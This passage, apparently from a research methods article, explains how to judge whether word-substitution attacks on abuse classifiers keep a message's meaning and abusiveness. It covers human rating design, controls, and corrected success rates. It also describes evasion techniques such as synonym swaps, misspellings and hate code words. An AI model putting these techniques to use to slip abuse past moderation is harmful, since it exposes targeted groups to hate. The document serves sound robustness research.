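The 0.98 limit can't be transferred to another study without care, because two encoders can give the same pair quite different scores. It applies to a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, whereas TextFooler's original limit applies to USE. A reported minimum similarity of 0.9 therefore means very little unless the paper names the encoder.

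The result of a similarity check also depends on which text each new version is compared with. TextFooler changes one word at a time, and Hauser and colleagues noticed that it compares each version with the previous one, not with the original. Every change can therefore pass the check while the text drifts further from the original. When they kept the same threshold but compared each version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news texts and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

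A high similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives. Of the four attacks in the study, BAE had the highest minimum USE similarity, 0.936, but the lowest human rating, 1.85 out of 7. It used a language model to generate substitutes that fit the sentence, and it set no minimum similarity between a substitute and the word it replaced.

### Where automatic scores are useful

Automatic scores cost almost nothing, anyone can reproduce them, and an attack can apply them to every candidate while it searches, which human raters could not do. The scores also partly reflect human judgment. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a swap as its word similarity or USE similarity rose. In Herel's study, the version of TextFooler with stricter limits rarely succeeded, but raters accepted most of what it produced. With BERTScore as the filter, they accepted all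 51 hate speech texts they checked.

This supports using the scores to filter out the worst candidates before people look at the rest. The scores can also help compare two versions of an attack on the same messages, provided that both change about the same number of words. They are much weaker evidence that the final texts kept their meaning, especially if the attack used the same score in its search, as Mathai's did.

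Encoders agree well with people on standard similarity tests, but they can still judge word-substitution attacks badly. On a common benchmark, USE has a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings, and a version of BERT reaches 0.87. The pairs of texts in that benchmark differ widely in wording and content, whereas the two texts in an attack share nearly all their words. The score then has to show whether changing one or two words kept the meaning.

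Strict filters also reject some changes that people would accept. Hauser and colleagues found that workers approved swaps that fell well below the limits Morris and colleagues had set. A low attack success rate under such limits may therefore understate how vulnerable a classifier is.

Recent evaluations use more specific criteria. *Q-FAKER* (2025), whose tasks include detecting toxic text, had four raters judge the label, meaning and naturalness of each text separately. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests language models with reworded questions and counts the meaning as preserved if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. People and a language model checked its riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. The *Brittlebench* definition suits questions with one right answer, but for an abuse classifier it would only test whether the text was still abusive,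 which it could be even if its meaning had changed.

### Running a human check

A human check is cheap enough for most studies. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 texts would cost $60 before fees. The sample should include only altered texts that misled the classifier. Raters should see each one beside its original, with the changed words marked, and judge whether the change preserves the meaning.

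Raters need clear instructions and test cases. In Hauser's first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The team then added a note explaining that the words had to mean the same, not just fit the same context. They also mixed in pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who got them wrong. Even with good instructions, people disagree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale, so a paper should report agreement as well as the average rating.

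Herel's raters accepted 27 of 100 altered texts from the offensive-language dataset. With a sample this small, the margin of error on that 27% is about 9 percentage points either way, so the true share of attacks that both succeeded and preserved the meaning could be from about 14% to 27%.

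## How to judge whether the abuse survived

Changing "moron" to "beginner" can remove the abuse from a message while keeping most of its meaning, and a message can stay abusive after a word is replaced with one that isn't a synonym. Raters therefore have to judge abuse directly, using a definition that matches the classifier's label.

Whether the abuse survived depends on the definition of abuse being used, because a swap can turn hate speech into another kind of abuse. *HateCheck* labels "Artists are parasites to our society" non-hateful because artists are not a protected group. If a swap produced this sentence by replacing the name of a religious group with "artists", a hate speech classifier should stop flagging it, but a toxicity classifier should still flag it.

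### Small edits that remove the abuse

Each non-hateful case in *HateCheck* is paired with a hateful one and differs from it as little as possible. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of them. Changing one word can evidently change how almost every reader labels a sentence. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends these contrasts to ten languages.

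Classifiers did much worse on the same cases. In December 2020, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. It got just 3.8% right when a sentence negated hate, for instance by saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. A second classifier is therefore a poor substitute for people in judging whether an edit removed the abuse.

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected similar edits of real tweets and of statements from psychological surveys. They asked crowd workers to remove the sexism while changing as little as possible. A claim that women are usually "not as smart as men" could become "not as tall as men". The workers produced 2,247 edits, and raters judged only 2.3% of them still sexist.

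### Abuse in words that are not synonyms

In autumn 2016, some Twitter users began replacing the names of groups with harmless words to avoid detection. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) lists "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews, among others. No thesaurus links these words to the groups, but readers who know the code understand that a threat against "skypes" is a threat against Jews.

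Whether a tweet containing a code word is hateful depends on how it uses the word. Magu and colleagues labelled 1,999 tweets and marked a tweet as hateful only if the word stood for a community and the tweet targeted that community. Under this rule, a tweet about a relative who "skypes" at dinner time was benign, and so was a tweet that used the code words to warn a racist user that others knew what the words meant.

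Raters who don't know the code may still recognise the hostility from context. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) gives the example of a demand to deport "foreign skypes", where the rest of the sentence shows that the word refers to people. Without such clues, an uninformed rater may call the message harmless, and the study would then count the abuse as lost when it was only harder to recognise.

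A glossary would help raters, but it could also influence their ratings. In a pilot study, Samory and colleagues found that when a tweet began "call me sexist, but", annotators assumed the rest was sexist, so the researchers removed the phrase before the main study. Raters with a glossary should therefore also see innocent uses of the same words, such as tweets about video calls.

Spelling can also add or remove abuse. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from text written by people. One was "democRATs", where the capitals turn a party's name into an insult. TextBugger, an attack that generates its own misspellings, changed "dumb" to "dub", which may no longer be an insult. These are character-level changes, but they show that two almost identical words can differ in how abusive they are.

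Le and colleagues asked raters which of two altered messages better preserved the original's meaning, and which a person was more likely to have written. On both questions, raters preferred the spellings taken from real users. They did not judge whether either message was still abusive.

### Four fifths still toxic, but without controls

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) did test whether the abuse survived. They ran twelve attacks on three classifiers and had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. More than half of these texts came from datasets of toxic comments, where they had attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had caught. Workers saw one altered comment at a time and rated its toxicity from 1 to 5. A comment counted as still toxic if its median rating was above 3.

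The table gives the percentage of labels preserved for five of the attacks and for all twelve together. The last column covers film reviews, where workers rated sentiment instead.

| Attack | Wikipedia comments | Tweets (Hatebase) | News-site comments | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words) | 79 | 78 | 74 | 31 |
| Particle swarm (words) | 73 | 81 | 78 | 52 |
| TextFooler (words) | 74 | 82 | 80 | 43 |
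| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 84 | 87 | 84 | 58 |
| TextBugger (mostly misspellings) | 89 | 79 | 85 | 67 |
| All twelve | 81.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 50.7 |

If about 81% of successful attacks leave the message toxic, only about a fifth succeed by removing the abuse. In one published example, the attack changed "moron" to "moon", but the comment stayed toxic because the rest of it still called its readers fools with no brains.

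DeepWordBug's results cast doubt on the 81%, however. DeepWordBug only misspells words, which rarely removes an insult, yet 13% to 16% of its messages fell short of the toxic rating. Raters might not have called some of the original messages toxic either. If so, TextFooler's swaps removed less abuse than its figures suggest.

The 50.7% for film reviews is also odd, because it is about what raters would achieve by guessing between two labels. Raters who tended to give every text a high score would be right about half the time on sentiment and almost always right on the toxic comments, because every original was labelled toxic. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of originals or of harmless comments, so readers can't tell whether this happened, or whether 81% is too high or too low.

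### Running the rating study

A better study would need only a few more kinds of text:

| Text to include | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The unaltered original | Whether these raters would have called the message abusive in the first place |
| A harmless message | Whether raters call everything abusive |
| A small edit that removes the abuse, such as "beginner" for "moron" | Whether raters notice the effect of one word |
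| The same text twice, for the question about meaning | How high a rating a perfect match receives |

Workers in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) rated identical pairs in this way. The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the successful attacks. Choosing the best examples by hand would inflate the result.
2. Mix in the controls. Don't tell raters which texts a program has altered or what the classifier decided.
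3. Divide the versions among the raters, so that nobody sees both the original and the altered message at this stage. Each rater should judge some originals and some altered texts, so that a strict rater affects both groups equally.
4. Ask whether the message is abusive, and give the definition. Allow "can't tell without context", as Samory and colleagues did. They also asked separately about sexist opinions and sexist wording, because a message can contain either one without the other.
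5. Ask whether the text reads as if a person wrote it. This question comes after the one about abuse, so that suspicion of tampering doesn't affect the more important answer.
6. Only then show the original beside the altered text, and ask whether the meaning is the same.
7. Report the results for the originals and every control along with those for the altered messages, and state how often raters agreed.

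*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* follows much of this order. Each participant first judged five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and saw matched pairs only at the end. Participants suspected a computer had changed 60% of the altered texts, but also 21% of the originals, so the 60% alone would make the attacks look easier to spot than they were.

Naturalness matters most if a human moderator also reads the messages and might become suspicious.

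Preservation rates from different studies are hard to compare. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) points out that there are no standard settings, and that the rates depend on the instructions, how strict the raters are and which texts they see. To claim that one attack preserves more abuse than another, a study needs the same raters to judge both.

### Why one majority label can mislead

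Suppose all five raters call the original message abusive and three of them call the altered one abusive. The majority label stays the same, although two people no longer see any abuse. If the number of "abusive" votes instead falls from three to two, one person's vote changes the majority label. A study should therefore publish the number of votes for each message as well as the majority label.

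Word swaps may produce many such divided votes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators could label posts hateful, offensive or neither. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". Replacing a slur with a milder insult can move a message towards this boundary. A model trained on the majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and about 58% accurate where they disagreed.

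The result also depends on who rates the text. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reviews evidence that annotators who don't know the subject can bias the majority, and that people with lived experience of it may see the same text differently. If two raters recognise an abusive code word and three don't, the majority will wrongly label the text "harmless". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group separately. A small rating study can instead report results for each group of raters.

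Annotators will probably agree less than they did in *HateCheck*, where kappa was 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Its developers wrote clear-cut cases and left out humour because people disagree about whether jokes are hateful. Samory and colleagues, who used a different version of kappa, report 0.62 for sexist content and 0.82 for sexist wording in the tweets and survey statements. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement on hate speech is common even with detailed guidelines.

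The original label may also be wrong, at least by the new raters' definition. Samory and colleagues took 678 tweets from each of two datasets, all labelled sexist by earlier researchers, and had new raters reassess them. The raters judged only 27% of one sample and 41% of the other to be sexist. If someone had run an attack on these tweets and had only the altered versions rated, most of the apparent loss of sexism would have come from the old labels.

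### A corrected success rate

In this invented example, a classifier catches 800 abusive messages. After word substitution, it misses 400 of them, so the attack success rate is 50%. Five raters judge a random 200 of those 400, and by majority vote 60 of them, or 30%, are no longer abusive. The other 140 are. The valid success rate is:

(400 / 800) × (140 / 200) = 0.50 × 0.70 = 35%

The 35% is an estimate because the raters saw only some of the successes. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

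1.96 × 0.50 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032

The interval therefore runs from about 32% to 38%. The usual formula, which gives this interval, is meant for a small sample from a large group. Here the 200 rated messages are half of all the successes, and allowing for that narrows the interval to about 33% to 37%. With only 50 rated messages, the same formula would give about 29% to 41%.

The interval doesn't account for disagreement among the raters. If the study required four of the five raters to call a message abusive, perhaps only 120 of the 200 would pass, and the valid rate would be 30%. In this case, the voting rule would affect the rate more than sampling error does.

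Rating the originals can also change the estimate. Suppose the raters call only 180 of the 200 originals abusive, and 138 of those are still rated abusive after the swap. The attack then preserved the abuse in 77% of cases (138 of 180), compared with the 70% estimated from the altered messages alone.

The denominator would have to change too, because some of the 800 messages were not abusive before the attack. If 90% were abusive, the corrected rate is 276 out of 720, or 38%. Checking the 90% figure requires rating some of the messages the classifier still caught, since those may be more clearly abusive than the ones it missed.

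A claim that the attack also preserved meaning needs a further count. Suppose the raters' answers about the 200 altered messages are:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Still abusive | 110 | 30 |
| No longer abusive | 14 | 46 |

Of the 400 messages attacked, 200 evaded the classifier, and 110 of those also stayed abusive and kept their meaning, a success rate of 27.5%. Multiplying the evasion rate (50%) by the separate shares for abuse (70%) and meaning (62%) would give only 21.7%, because messages that keep their meaning are also more likely to stay abusive. Raters therefore need to judge abuse and meaning on the same messages.

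### Protecting the raters

The study in this example would show people hundreds of insults. Five raters would judge each of 200 altered messages, their 200 originals and 100 harmless controls, for a total of 2,500 judgements, not counting any comparisons of meaning. Asthana and colleagues paid ten cents per judgement for short texts, a rate they set so that workers would earn at least $15 an hour. At that rate, the 2,500 judgements would cost $250 before fees.

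The *HateCheck* annotators each judged about 2,000 cases. They earned £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and were also paid for training and meetings. Samory and colleagues warned workers about offensive language in the qualification task. Warnings let people make an informed choice and good pay rewards them fairly, but there is little evidence on how well such measures prevent distress.

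A study can also limit how much abuse each person reads. Raters should be able to skip messages or stop without losing pay, and they should work in short sessions. Removing the worst messages would also protect raters, but the result would then apply only to milder abuse.

### Language models as raters

A language model could do much of this reading instead of people, but it would also be acting as an abuse classifier and may make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. In the study by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels on 86% of one set of unaltered messages and 87.6% of a second set of 900. About a fifth of the messages it labelled hateful in the second set were harmless according to the human labels.

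Such errors can distort a preservation rate even when overall agreement is high. The figures for the first set imply that GPT-5-mini labelled about 92% of the hateful messages and about 18% of the harmless ones as hateful. At those rates, it would call about 139 of the 200 messages in the example abusive, almost the same number as the human raters did, but only because about 11 errors in each direction would cancel out. If only 100 messages had stayed abusive, it would count about 110, and if 180 had, about 169.

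Recent studies support using language models for this judgment, as long as their labels are checked. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from models, trained human coders and crowd workers on the same texts. The models' labels matched people's more often when people agreed with each other, and the disagreements clustered in the same texts. When a model and a person label an altered message differently, the message may simply be ambiguous.

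*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) warns that a model can rank systems much as people do but disagree with people on individual texts. A model that picks the better of two attacks could still give the wrong preservation rate for both. The paper recommends checking each model, prompt and quality separately, so good results on naturalness wouldn't justify using the same model to judge whether the abuse survived.

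The prompt also needs care. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* notes that models' hate speech labels can change with cues about political parties, personas or suggested answers, so a prompt that mentions an attack or includes the classifier's label could affect the rating.

Human agreement is also the right standard for judging a model's performance. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), a study of 17 language models, had 55 people from varied backgrounds label 100 examples to estimate how much agreement was realistic. *Rating the Raters* (2026) cautions that models that look highly accurate on some benchmarks may still be unable to replace people in judging hate speech.

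In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labels each discussion, a second model estimates whether the label is wrong, and people decide the doubtful cases. For altered messages, people should also check a random sample of the labels not flagged as doubtful, because a successful attack may cause errors that the second model misses.

### When a change of meaning is acceptable

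Researchers who attack a classifier to train a better one may find any loss of detection useful to know about. If a small change of wording stops the classifier from flagging a message, its decision depended on that wording, whatever the new message means. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts obvious errors in altered text when the purpose is to make a model more robust, but says that changing the correct answer defeats that purpose.

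This defence works for messages that are still abusive even though their meaning has changed. Rusert's "self-promotion baboon", for example, is still an insult that a classifier should learn to flag. The spellings that Le and colleagues collected are probably good training material for the same reason. When they trained a BERT classifier on such spellings from a separate set of news comments, the success rate of their attack fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments and from 82% to 30% on hate speech.

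If word substitution removes the abuse from a message, the original "abusive" label is wrong. Training on the altered message with that label, as in the cyberbullying study, could teach the classifier to flag harmless messages.

*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argues that if the altered texts had wrong labels, training on them would sharply reduce performance on unaltered text. Accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, which the paper takes as a sign that most labels were still correct. This test is weaker for abuse because an ordinary test set contains few harmless messages that differ from an insult by one word. Contrasting examples like those in *HateCheck* would test for the problem directly.

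Messages that are no longer abusive can still be useful for training if someone corrects the label. Samory and colleagues replaced half of the non-sexist training examples with their edited tweets, labelled non-sexist. A simple classifier trained without the edited tweets scored about 90% on one test set of original tweets, but below 70% when edited tweets replaced the non-sexist ones in that set. Across their experiments, models trained with the edited tweets did as well or better on the edited test sets and, within the margin of error, no worse on the original ones.

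A loss of detection is therefore evidence that a classifier is sensitive to particular words, even if no one has checked whether the altered messages are still abusive. If their labels are corrected, the altered messages can also be evidence that retraining made the classifier more reliable. A paper that claims users can get abuse past the classifier needs the valid success rate, which is 35% in the example.
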